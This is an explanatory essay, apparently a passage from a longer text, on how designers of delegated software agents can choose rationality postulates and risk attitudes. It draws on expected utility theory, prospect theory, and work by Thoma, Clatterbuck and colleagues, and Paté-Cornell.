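# Designing decision-making software agents to satisfy chosen rationality postulates

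## Decision rules, rationality postulates and how people depart from them

A delegated agent is a software agent that makes decisions on behalf of a person or a group. A traveller who has to be in another city by Friday morning might tell one to buy the flight. The agent finds a direct flight for €500 and a €300 itinerary with a short connection that travellers miss about one time in five. The right ticket depends on how much a late arrival would hurt this traveller, how much €200 matters to them, and how the agent weighs one against the other. The designer chooses how the agent does this weighing.

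Decision theory sets out conditions, called postulates or axioms, that a consistent chooser should meet. A designer can build an agent whose choices obey them, but people regularly violate them in predictable ways. An agent that obeys the postulates will therefore sometimes make choices its user would not have made. Copying the user instead would reproduce the user's inconsistencies along with their tastes. The designer has to decide whether the agent should choose consistently or as its user would.

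In *Great Expectations. Part I* (2003), Chu and Halpern raised the problem of how designers of software agents can customize rationality postulates. Designers face this problem because an agent's information may not fit a single set of probabilities, and its user may describe outcomes as "terrific" or "terrible" without assigning them numbers. Chu and Halpern proposed generalized expected utility, which lets a designer impose some postulates and leave out others.

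### Acts, lotteries and decision rules

Most of the vocabulary comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* appeared in 1954. A state of the world is a description of whatever the decision maker does not control and that bears on the result. A consequence is what the decision maker ends up with. An act is an option, described by the consequence it has in each possible state. The traveller's two acts look like this:

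| Act | First leg runs on time | First leg runs late |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the connecting itinerary | On time, €300 spent | Late, €300 spent |
| Buy the direct flight | On time, €500 spent | On time, €500 spent |

A lottery is an option whose outcomes have known probabilities. If airline records put the chance of a late first leg at 20%, the connecting itinerary is a lottery with an 80% chance of a punctual arrival. Often there are no such records. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) gives the example of a horse race, where the payoffs are known but the probability that a given horse wins is not, so bettors must supply their own probabilities. Savage's theory applies even to a race that is already over, as long as the bettor does not know the result. Judgment can be needed even when there are good records. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*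 (2015), a mountaineer with full weather statistics for the region must still judge whether they apply to the day of the climb.

A decision rule is a procedure that takes beliefs and tastes and returns a ranking of the available options. One example is ranking tickets by price, cheapest first. Chu and Halpern distinguish the decision situation, which consists of the acts, states and consequences, from the decision problem, which adds one person's beliefs and tastes. Two travellers choosing between the same two flights share a situation but have different problems if their beliefs or tastes differ, and both can use the same rule. A postulate is a condition that the ranking must meet, such as "if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C". Ranking tickets by price satisfies this postulate.

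### Expected utility

The best-known rule ranks options by expected utility: the probability-weighted average of the utilities of an option's outcomes. Utility, written u, is a number for how much the decision maker wants an outcome. For a lottery L that yields outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₙ,

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

Suppose the traveller's utility is 1 for arriving on time for €300, 0.9 for arriving on time for €500, and 0 for arriving late. The connecting itinerary then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the direct flight has 0.9, so the agent buys the direct flight. For a traveller with less at stake on Friday, the utility of arriving on time for €500 might be 0.7, and an agent following the same rule would buy the connecting itinerary.

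The 0.9 can be measured using a method that Frank Ramsey suggested in 1926 and that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later suggested in their own theory of utility. The worst outcome is given a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The traveller is then asked how reliable the connection would have to be for the two tickets to be equally good. If the answer is 90%, the direct flight has a utility of 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example with holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

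The endpoints of a utility scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok moves to 4, still three quarters of the way up. In general, a·u + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a. This becomes awkward when an agent serves a group, because one member's 0.9 and another's 0.9 are not on a common scale. Their sum is meaningless without an assumption about how the scales compare.

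### The postulates of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage

Why average at all? An agent could just as well rank lotteries by their worst outcome, or by their likeliest one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered in 1944 by moving the argument from the formula to the ranking. They put four conditions on a ranking of lotteries:

1. Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. A tie is allowed, but having no view is not.
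2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. An agent that breaks this condition may fall to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it with a certain loss.
3. Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two ranks higher.

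The question about the connection's reliability assumes continuity, since without it there might be no percentage at which the two tickets are equally good. Continuity also rules out treating any outcome as so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking. Some people object to this because they say they would not risk their lives for $10 at any odds. The usual reply is that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

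Savage's postulates do a similar job for acts, where nobody has supplied the probabilities. Leaving out a seventh, which matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences, they come to this in plain words:

- P1: the ranking of acts is complete and transitive.
- P2, the sure-thing principle: states in which two acts have the same consequence do not affect their ranking.
- P3: a better consequence stays better whichever event occurs, setting aside events that make no difference to the decision maker's preferences.
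- P4: which of two events a person would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- P5: the decision maker strictly prefers some act to some other.
- P6: if one act beats another, it is possible to cut the states into finitely many pieces, so small that changing either act's consequence on any one piece, to anything at all, leaves the winner in front.

P2 is the counterpart of independence, and it has caused most of the argument. Pawitan and Lee explain it with four bets on a race between horses A, B and C. Someone may prefer winning $100 if A wins to winning $100 if B wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 if C wins, P2 requires that the preference stay the same, because the extra money is the same in both. Savage's own illustration was a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat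 would, and concludes that he should buy. Pawitan and Lee object that this illustrates dominance, a simpler idea that compares two acts state by state, whereas P2 concerns four acts. Their objection has merit, because a reader can accept the businessman's reasoning and still reject what P2 requires in the horse race.

P3 can fail when the value of a consequence depends on the state. Money, for example, has a different value to a sick person than to a healthy one. The standard fix is to include the state in the description of the consequence, so that "lemonade" becomes "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage also assumed that the decision maker ranks every possible assignment of consequences to states, which would then include an act that delivers lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. Chu and Halpern drop this assumption and allow a smaller set of acts. This suits software because a booking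 agent does not need to rank tickets that could not exist.

Unlike the earlier postulates, P5 and P6 are included because the proof needs them. P6 in effect requires events of arbitrarily small probability. A race between three horses has no such events, but adding a coin that someone can toss as often as needed would supply them. An agent can fail P6 merely because its list of states is short, and few people would call that irrational.

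### What a representation theorem proves

A representation theorem states that choices satisfy certain postulates exactly when some rule of a given form could have produced them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking of lotteries satisfies their four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking. That function is unique apart from its zero and its unit. If a person's ranking of acts satisfies Savage's postulates, it determines a single probability function over states and a utility function over consequences, and the person ranks acts by the resulting expected utility. The probabilities are derived from the person's preferences, so someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails counts as thinking heads more likely.

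By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent that chooses by correctly computing expected utility satisfies all four axioms, so its designer does not need to check them separately. The theorem also implies that any agent satisfying the four axioms chooses as if it computed expected utility, however it is implemented.

The theorem does not establish that the agent's utilities are good ones. An agent that ranks tickets by average price, cheapest first, and ignores arrival times maximizes expected utility, with the negative of the price as its utility. It therefore satisfies all four axioms, even if its user arrives late. An agent that always bought the most expensive ticket would satisfy them too. Savage's postulates also do not require accurate beliefs. An agent can satisfy all of them while assigning a probability of one in a million to missing a connection, and still miss connections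 repeatedly.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the probabilities and utilities derived in Savage's proof need not be the person's actual beliefs and desires, and another formula might fit the same preferences and match the person's psychology better. The same note tentatively favours treating them as the person's actual beliefs and desires, as the best explanation of the preferences. This question is sometimes easier to answer for a program, because the designer may have entered the utilities directly.

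### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories

Pawitan and Lee recount that Savage saw two uses for a set of axioms. The first is empirical: the axioms predict what people will do and are judged by how accurate the predictions are. The second is normative: the axioms give people grounds for changing choices that violate them, much as someone who accepts the premises of an argument has to accept what follows. Savage used his axioms this way when his first reaction to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais conflicted with his theory, and he corrected his reaction to fit the theory.

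The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* adds a prescriptive use of theories to the descriptive and normative ones. A descriptive theory explains or predicts the choices people make, a normative theory sets the standard for judging them, and a prescriptive theory recommends what a particular chooser, with particular limits, ought to do. Arithmetic illustrates the difference between normative and prescriptive theories. Peano's axioms are the standard for correct addition, but teachers don't use them to teach children to add.

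In 1967, Savage described a problem for his own postulates, in which a person has to bet money on a remote digit of π. The postulates require the bettor to act on everything that follows logically from what he knows, so he ought to compute the digit even if the computation costs more than the prize. A software booking agent with ten seconds to answer faces much the same problem. A designer who adopts the postulates as a standard still has to write a procedure that the machine can run in time. The designer also needs a descriptive theory of how people choose, because most of the evidence about a user's tastes comes from the user's own choices, which may be inconsistent.

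### The common ratio effect

Two questions are enough to show a departure from expected utility. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this pair famous:

- Would you rather have 3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of 4,000 and otherwise nothing?
- Would you rather have a 25% chance of 3,000, or a 20% chance of 4,000, and in both cases otherwise nothing?

People usually choose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair of options is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. A reversal of preference between two lotteries when all winning probabilities shrink by the same factor is called the common ratio effect.

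No utility function fits both answers. Set u(0) = 0, which the free choice of zero permits. Then:

First answer: u(3,000) > 0.8·u(4,000).
Second answer: 0.2·u(4,000) > 0.25·u(3,000), which, times four, is 0.8·u(4,000) > u(3,000).

The two lines contradict each other for any u, so assuming greater risk aversion does not resolve the contradiction. The choices violate the independence axiom. A 25% chance of 3,000 is a 25% chance of receiving "3,000 for certain" and a 75% chance of nothing. A 20% chance of 4,000 is a 25% chance of playing the 80% gamble and a 75% chance of nothing. Both options add the same 75% chance of nothing, so under independence the ranking should not change.

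Professional money managers also violate the sure-thing principle. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 of them two choices at a workshop. The first was between a certain $25,000 and a bet on how much the Dow Jones index would gain by the next day's close. The bet paid $25,000 if the index gained less than 30 points, nothing if it gained 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it gained more. The second choice was the same except that both options paid nothing if the index gained less than 30 points. Under the sure-thing principle, this change should not affect which option people prefer, because both options still pay the same amount in that case. But 68% took the safe option in the first choice, 77% took the riskier option in the second, and 53% did both.

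Those percentages also imply that 39% of the managers answered consistently and only 8% reversed in the opposite direction. Careless answering would have spread the reversals more evenly. In a second group, 98 Stanford students bet on a football game, with one in ten playing for real money. Of these students, 46% made the typical reversal and, by the same arithmetic, 16% made the opposite one. Roughly two in five people in each group satisfied the principle on the pair of choices they saw. A designer should therefore expect the reversal to be common but not assume that any particular user will make it.

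### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published the descriptive model called prospect theory in 1979 to account for answers like these, and revised it in 1992. It modifies expected utility in two ways.

A value function, v, replaces utility. It applies to gains and losses from a reference point, often the person's current position, whereas expected utility theory usually applies utility to final wealth. The curve flattens as gains or losses grow, so each additional hundred gained or lost matters less than the one before. It is steeper for losses, and Tversky and Kahneman originally estimated that a loss counts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality reports a 2024 meta-analysis by Brown, Imai, Vieider and Camerer with a mean of 1.97 and a median of 1.69, which suggests that the effect is real but probably smaller than first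 estimated.

The other alteration is probability weighting, in which people choose as if a stated probability were larger or smaller than it is. They tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, with the crossover at about one third. Changes in probability have the most effect near 0 and 1. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1 has more impact than raising it from 0.3 to 0.4. In the bounded rationality entry's example, people in a hypothetical game of Russian roulette would pay more to reduce the number of bullets from one to none than from four to three.

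For a lottery with one prize x, won with probability p, the theory assigns the value w(p) × v(x), where

v(x) = x^0.88 and w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

These are the usual figures for gains and come from the 1992 paper. The 1992 version applies w to the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, whereas the 1979 version transformed each probability separately. The two versions agree when there is only one prize. When there are several, the 1979 version could rank a lottery above one that shifted probability towards better outcomes, a mistake few people want in a theory of choice or an agent.

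The four options come out as follows, with products taken before rounding:

| Option | v(x) | w(p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1,148 | 1 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.607 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 1,148 | 0.291 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 1,478 | 0.261 | 386 |

The sure 3,000 wins the first comparison and the 20% chance of 4,000 wins the second, which matches the usual pair of answers. The switch comes from the probability weights. With the stated probabilities, the 4,000 gamble would win both times, by 1,183 to 1,148 and then by 296 to 287. The gamble wins when the chance of 4,000 divided by the chance of 3,000 exceeds 0.78, which is v(3,000) divided by v(4,000). The stated probabilities give a ratio of 0.8 in both questions. Weighting changes it to 0.61 in the first, where the 3,000 is certain, and 0.90 in the second.

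A model can fit people's answers well even if the answers are unwise, and what an agent should do about them depends partly on whether the weights are errors or preferences. Psychologists have traditionally taken them for errors in judging probability. One piece of evidence is a 2004 study by Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, in which the distortion appeared to vanish when people learned the odds by drawing samples instead of reading a description. The economist Peter Wakker represents another view, that people understand the stated odds but prefer to act as if they were different. An agent that sticks to the stated odds helps its user if the weights are errors, but overrides something the user wants if they are preferences.

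## Deciding whose attitude to risk the agent should have

An agent that maximizes expected utility can be cautious or bold. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022), the philosopher Johanna Thoma compares a certain £100 with a 50% chance of £300 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays £150 on average, so an agent whose utility is the number of pounds takes it. In a talk on the same argument, Thoma used the square root of the number of pounds instead. The certain £100 then has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 17.32 = 8.66, so the agent takes the £100. Both agents satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, so the designer can't use the axioms to choose between them.

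A risk-averse person accepts a lower average outcome to reduce the spread of possible outcomes. A risk-neutral person considers only the average, and a risk-seeking person accepts a lower average for a chance at a better outcome.

An agent will have some attitude to risk even if its designer does not choose one. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) compares how three families of language models fill in investor questionnaires. Llama scored as fairly conservative, Gemini as moderate and GPT as moderately aggressive, and the scores changed when the prompt gave the model a risk tolerance, age or level of wealth. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports stable attitudes in some models across navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. A booking agent built on one of these models could become more or less cautious because its maker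 switched to another supplier's model.

### How risk averse people are

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) collects evidence on how people's attitudes to risk differ. The clearest evidence comes from a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, in which people made ten choices between two lotteries. Option A paid $2.00 or $1.60, and option B paid $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize was the same for both options and rose from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes A four times and then switches to B, because B's average payout first exceeds A's in the fifth choice ($1.98 against $1.80). Depending on the version of the experiment, 56–81% of people were risk averse and stayed with A for longer, 13–29% were risk neutral, and 6–15% were risk seeking.

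Choices over a few dollars may not reveal much about how someone treats their savings. But in 1980 Binswanger offered farmers in India lotteries with prizes that sometimes exceeded a month's income. Nearly all the farmers were somewhat risk averse, and they became more so as the stakes rose. There is therefore good evidence that most people are risk averse. It is much harder to measure how risk averse a given person is, since different ways of eliciting the attitude give different answers.

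Whether this caution conflicts with expected utility depends on what the utilities measure. The traveller's 0.9 for the direct flight came from a question about gambles, so it already includes the traveller's caution. Designers often write an objective function instead, which might award a self-driving car points for speed, fuel economy and safety, and then have the car maximize its average score. If the points measure how good each outcome is, the car is risk neutral about goodness. This method leaves out what Thoma calls "pure" risk aversion, which is preferring a safer option even though each extra unit of the good is worth as much as the last.

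### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine two people, Nate and Kate, planning dinner. Both value a new restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre old one, and both think they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new one. Nate tries the new restaurant, while Kate books the old one. An assistant that had only their rankings and the odds could not book correctly for both.

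Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for such an assistant. A proxy agent represents its user and reproduces the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is used to get good results, and its maker sets its attitude to risk or keeps it within limits.

The case for proxies depends partly on whether people care about risks in themselves. Suppose a cautious saver learns that a financial adviser gambled their whole pension and won, earning slightly more than a safe investment would have. If the saver cares only about money, the adviser has done no harm. But many savers would feel harmed by the gamble itself, and a proxy would have respected their aversion to it. Proxies are also useful for representing people, because when an assistant arranges meetings in someone's name, others will reasonably take its choices to be that person's own.

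The case for tools rests on seeing caution as a strategy, which can be a poor one. Someone who picks the safe investment every time will very probably retire with less. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a table from the broker Charles Schwab showing what $10,000 would have become between 1970 and 2014. A conservative portfolio would have grown to $389,519, with a maximum loss of 14%, and an aggressive one to $892,028, with a maximum loss of 44.4%. These are hypothetical results for a single period, so they don't establish how much less a cautious investor will earn in future. They do illustrate an advantage of tools, which is that a maker can publish a track record for a version that many people use, but not for an agent fitted to one person.

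People also delegate to others whose values differ from theirs. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) gives medical decisions as an example and argues that such delegation makes sense when the delegate's greater competence outweighs the difference in values. This argument supports delegating pension decisions to a tool, because expertise about risk exists there. It gives little support for delegating the restaurant booking, since nobody knows better than Kate how much a ruined evening would bother her.

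Many products will fall between the two models. Clatterbuck and colleagues list seven arrangements. At one end, the agent defers completely to the user, and at the other, the maker fixes one attitude for everybody. In between, a maker could defer to users but refuse extreme settings, start with a default that partly adapts to the user, or offer a menu of agents with fixed attitudes. A maker could also vary the attitude by domain, so that a financial agent is more cautious than one that books restaurants.

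When the maker knows nothing about the user's attitude to risk, the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a carpool driver finds the back seatbelts broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that too much caution also harms people, by depriving them of gains, and that treating this harm as less serious than an actual loss already assumes strong risk aversion. Their reply is convincing for investments, where the gain and the loss are both money, but weaker for the seatbelts, because no amount of punctuality makes up for a serious injury. A cautious default is easiest to justify when the worst outcome is irreversible.

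### Who answers for a reckless agent

Suppose a user asks for a reckless agent and it does damage. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that current agents cannot be accountable, because accountability requires understanding why an action was wrong, so only the people around the agent can be held accountable. They borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in which an adult supervises a child who robs a bank with a gun. The child does most of the work, but the adult is responsible for the robbery.

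The user's share of responsibility depends on who was supervising. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck. If the person inside was told to watch the road and take over, it makes sense to hold that person accountable. In the other, a Google car hit a bus after wrongly predicting that the bus would yield. If the passenger had no way to supervise, and Google monitored and updated the car, Google was at least partly responsible. The company accepted some responsibility at the time.

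By the same reasoning, a user who knowingly picks a bold setting takes on some of the responsibility for it, and the maker keeps the rest. A maker who never tests how the agent behaves is negligent, like a driver who never has the brakes checked. A maker who sells a setting knowing that it will put a client's savings into lottery tickets is close to reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend limits on the available attitudes, published test results and a clear statement of who is responsible for what. They don't say how bold a setting must be to count as reckless, because that depends on the stakes and the domain. They think that fitting an agent very accurately to its user might reduce the maker's legal liability, but not the moral responsibility for having built it.

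Limiting a single "risk aversion" setting would not be enough, because the designer also has to specify which outcomes the caution applies to. In another of their examples, a passenger is very risk averse about being late, and the car works out that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives the best chance of arriving on time, even though this would be reckless with people's lives.

Another safeguard is to have the user approve each decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed people on 45 everyday and work scenarios and found that they preferred to let AI do substantial parts of a task while people kept oversight, approval or the final decision. But approval transfers responsibility only if the user has the time and information to refuse. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 alerted its safety driver 0.2 seconds before impact, and prosecutors charged only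 the driver. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that companies that make agents may be tempted to protect themselves in a similar way, by asking for approval at the last second. A booking agent would do this if it asked for approval just before the fare expired and left out the 20% chance of a late first leg.

### The moral proxy problem

So far we have assumed that the agent has one user. But the same program may run in a million cars, and whoever sets its attitude to risk sets it for all of them. Thoma argues that this changes which attitude is right.

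Thoma assumes that artificial agents are not yet responsible for what they do, so each one acts as a moral proxy for some human. That human could be a low-level agent, meaning the person who would otherwise have faced the choice, such as a car's owner, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator, who controls the behavior of many copies. The moral proxy problem is to decide which of them the artificial agent stands in for. Thoma's examples are meant to show that designers can't ignore this problem, because the right choice for one can differ from the right choice for the other when outcomes are uncertain.

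In the first, a computerized rescue centre has one team and two accidents. Sending the team to Accident 1 saves one person for certain. Sending it to Accident 2 gives a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. Every life counts equally and nothing else differs, so a risk-neutral centre chooses Accident 2, which saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose Accident 1, even after reflection, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. For anyone who disagrees, she lowers the chance of saving three to 34%. Choosing Accident 2 still saves more people on average (1.02), but few people would criticize a coordinator who took the certain rescue.

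Thoma then supposes that a designer must make 100 such choices at once, all in the same way. The chance is still 50%, and each rescue is independent of the others. Always choosing Accident 1 saves exactly 100 people, while always choosing Accident 2 saves 150 on average, and Thoma puts the chance of saving fewer than 100 at under 0.5%. She argues that the safe option is unreasonably cautious at this scale.

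The binomial distribution gives the exact figures. Over n rescues, the risky policy does worse if fewer than n/3 succeed. For 100 rescues, that means 33 successes or fewer, which has a probability of about 0.04%. The table also covers the 34% version.

| Number of independent rescues | Chance that the risky policy saves fewer people, at 50% | Same, at 34% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 66% |
| 10 | 17% | 54% |
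| 100 | 0.04% | 46% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 33% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 8% |

Thoma's conclusion eventually holds in both columns, but the number of rescues it takes varies greatly. If the risky option is better by d on average and its outcomes have a standard deviation of s, the chance that it has done worse overall after n rescues depends on d√n/s. That chance falls to 1% after about 50 rescues in the first version and about 27,000 in the second. A designer with a few hundred users and a risky option that is only slightly better on average cannot argue that it is almost certain to do better overall.

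A risk-averse designer can also reach Thoma's result. Suppose the designer's utility is the square root of the number of people saved. For one rescue, Accident 1 has a utility of 1 and Accident 2 has an expected utility of 0.5 × √3 ≈ 0.87, so the designer prefers Accident 1. But when the square root is applied to the total saved over 100 rescues, the safe policy gives 10 and the risky one about 12.2, so the designer prefers the risky policy. It would be a mistake to have each copy of the agent apply the square root to its own rescue, since all 100 would then choose Accident 1.

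Her second example is closer to ordinary driving. A self-driving car is approaching someone stumbling at the roadside, while a car carrying two people comes up behind in the next lane. Staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing the pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing the two people in the other car. Changing lanes has fewer expected deaths, 0.002 against 0.003, but a cautious driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 independent cases, always staying in lane kills 300 people on average, and always changing lanes kills 200. Always staying in lane has about a 0.1% chance of killing fewer than 250 people, and always changing lanes has about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

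Economists have long known that people turn down a single gamble but accept a long run of it, which is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory. Thoma points out that nobody in her examples has to be inconsistent, because the coordinator faces one choice and the designer faces a hundred, and each may respond reasonably.

A single user can also be in the designer's position of facing many gambles. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100. The average gain is $125 a toss (they mistakenly give $250), and the chance of being behind after 100 tosses is about 7%. An agent that makes hundreds of small purchases a year for someone also takes many gambles on that person's behalf. This is a reason for even a faithful proxy to take more risk on each purchase than its user would on a single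 one.

### What each answer gives up

One response is to treat the agent as standing in for its user and let users adjust its attitude to risk. Thoma thinks the best argument for this is liberal neutrality, the idea that companies and governments should not impose one view on matters where reasonable people disagree. Users are also close to the consequences, since they decide to deploy the agent, may witness the accident, and have to live with the memory. However, the combined outcomes across users will almost certainly be worse. In the driving example, 100,000 cautious settings would mean about 100 more deaths.

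The other response is to treat the agent as standing in for the designer or regulator and make it risk neutral in each choice. This fits the designer's position, because designers determine thousands of outcomes at once. But the agent will then sometimes save nobody when it could have saved someone for certain, and its user may find that indefensible. This response also gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make. Designers who use the usual method of maximizing an average score adopt this response by default, often without anyone having argued for it.

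In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, Thoma (2021) argues that even if designers and users share responsibility, they have to agree whether they are discussing one rescue or a hundred before they can negotiate over the right policy. Thoma allows that the answer may vary by context. A reader of the article objected that the individual view may give no answer, since it permits a coordinator to choose either accident. This is a difficulty for a rescue centre, which has no single user whose attitude could break the tie, but it matters less for a booking agent, which can ask its user.

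### Correlated risks, unequal losses and missing consent

Thoma's figures assume that the rescues are independent. Copies of one program can easily break this assumption because they share the same errors. Suppose the model behind the 50% estimate is wrong, and the true chance of success is equally likely to be 30% or 70% for every rescue. The risky policy still saves 1.5 people per rescue on average. But its chance of saving fewer people than the safe policy is 33% over 10 rescues, 39% over 100 and 49% over 1,000. More repetitions make a bad total more likely here because they don't average out the shared error. Something similar can happen in markets, where Clatterbuck and colleagues point to the sudden crashes associated with high-frequency trading programs.

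With correlation, the risky policy still has the higher average, but it is no longer nearly certain to do better, which is what made caution look unreasonable. The designer again has to weigh a higher average against a substantial chance of a worse result, just as the human coordinator did.

A policy with a good total can also leave some people worse off. One person who takes the coin toss 100 times receives all the winnings and bears all the losses. If 100 people take it once each, the group gains $12,500 on average, but about 50 of them lose $750. Nobody receives the average unless the winners compensate the losers. Thoma deliberately sets aside the question of how fairly a policy distributes risk, but it matters for her rescue example. Four people's survival depends on the choice, one at Accident 1 and three at Accident 2. If everyone is equally likely to be any of the four, the safe policy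 gives each person a 25% chance of survival and the risky policy gives 37.5%. Even a very cautious person should then prefer the risky policy, because the only outcomes for that person are living and dying, and the risky policy makes living more likely. But suppose villagers are always the lone victim and townspeople are always among the three. Then the risky policy takes a certain rescue away from every villager, even though it saves more people on average.

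Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This is a reasonable test for common policies. The risky rescue policy passes when everyone faces the same odds and fails when the losers are always villagers.

A common objection to designers who impose a common attitude is that the people affected may never have agreed to it, but this applies to personal settings as well. The stumbling pedestrian consented to neither the manufacturer's policy nor the car owner's preferences. Thoma notes in her talk that restricting someone's choices to protect others is not usually paternalism. So where strangers bear the risk, their lack of consent favours a public rule they can contest over a private setting they cannot see. It does not favour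 leaving that rule to the manufacturer. Clatterbuck and colleagues worry that a few companies could end up making decisions that millions of people used to make, with little democratic oversight.

### Matching the decision-maker: four examples from Paté-Cornell

The risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* that AI systems' risk preferences should be consistent with those of humans. She assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and measures its attitude to risk by −U″(x)/U′(x), which is how sharply the utility curve bends at x relative to its slope. If the curve is a straight line, the ratio is zero and the agent is risk neutral. If the ratio is the same at every x, the agent has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which is a convenient target when training a language model. Since no attitude is right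 for everybody, Paté-Cornell wants the decision maker to be able to see the agent's attitude and change it.

Her first example is a patient whose mammogram and needle biopsy were both negative, though the image remained slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient was less risk averse than the system, knew her own medical history and had a second opinion, so she declined. She was still free of cancer 25 years later. Paté-Cornell says the decision turned out to be right, but a good outcome does not show that the odds justified it. The patient disagreed with the system about the facts of her case as well as about risk, so changing the system's risk attitude would have resolved only part of the disagreement.

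The second example is a commander facing an attack by autonomous drones. An immediate counterattack might save the commander's forces, but a short delay might allow diplomacy to prevent escalation. Paté-Cornell argues that commanders must be able to stop automatic systems, although she recognizes that this could make those systems more vulnerable. The third example is from sailing, where Emirates Team New Zealand won the America's Cup in October 2024 with an AI adviser that the owner, the skipper and to some degree the crew helped design. A skipper's willingness to take risks can change during a race as competitors do better or worse than expected, so an attitude to risk fixed at the start may become wrong.

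Her last example is a self-driving car with a knob that passengers could turn to set their own level of risk aversion. She sees a liability problem if the car crashes with the knob set to high risk tolerance.

Her principle works well for the patient and the skipper, who make the decision and bear most of its consequences. It is less helpful for the commander and the passenger, because other people are in danger and "consistent with humans" does not specify which humans. In those cases, designers need to answer Thoma's question first.

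### A procedure for choosing

A designer can sort most cases by asking what the agent's output is for and who bears the losses.

1. **Will anyone act on the choice, or is it a forecast?** An airline may want to know which ticket a traveller will buy. The agent should then reproduce the traveller's attitude, inconsistencies included, and its maker should judge it by its accuracy. Simulated people in experiments belong here too. A good forecast is not yet a reason to buy that ticket for the traveller.
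2. **If the agent acts, does its user bear the losses?** When it buys the ticket with the traveller's own money, it should follow the traveller's attitude, within limits that rule out ruin. The designer should ask about a year of trips as well as a single one, because the traveller may want more boldness over the longer run.
3. **Do other people bear the losses?** An airline's system that hands out scarce seats after a storm needs a common policy. The designer should calculate the totals with shared errors included, check whether the same passengers keep losing, and name someone with the authority to approve the policy and answer for it.
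4. **Does the agent do more than one of these jobs?** If so, the designer should separate them. A car's passenger can decide how much to risk being late, while a public rule decides how much danger the car may impose on pedestrians.

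## Choosing postulates about ranking options: transitivity and completeness

Once designers know whom the agent acts for, they can choose the postulates its rankings will satisfy. Transitivity and completeness come first because they apply to any ranking, even of options that carry no risk.

### How a reasonable rule can produce a cycle

An agent with a complete and transitive ranking can find the best of a hundred tickets in 99 comparisons. It compares two tickets, keeps the winner, and compares that with the next ticket until it reaches the end of the list. Transitivity guarantees that the final winner is at least as good as every eliminated ticket.

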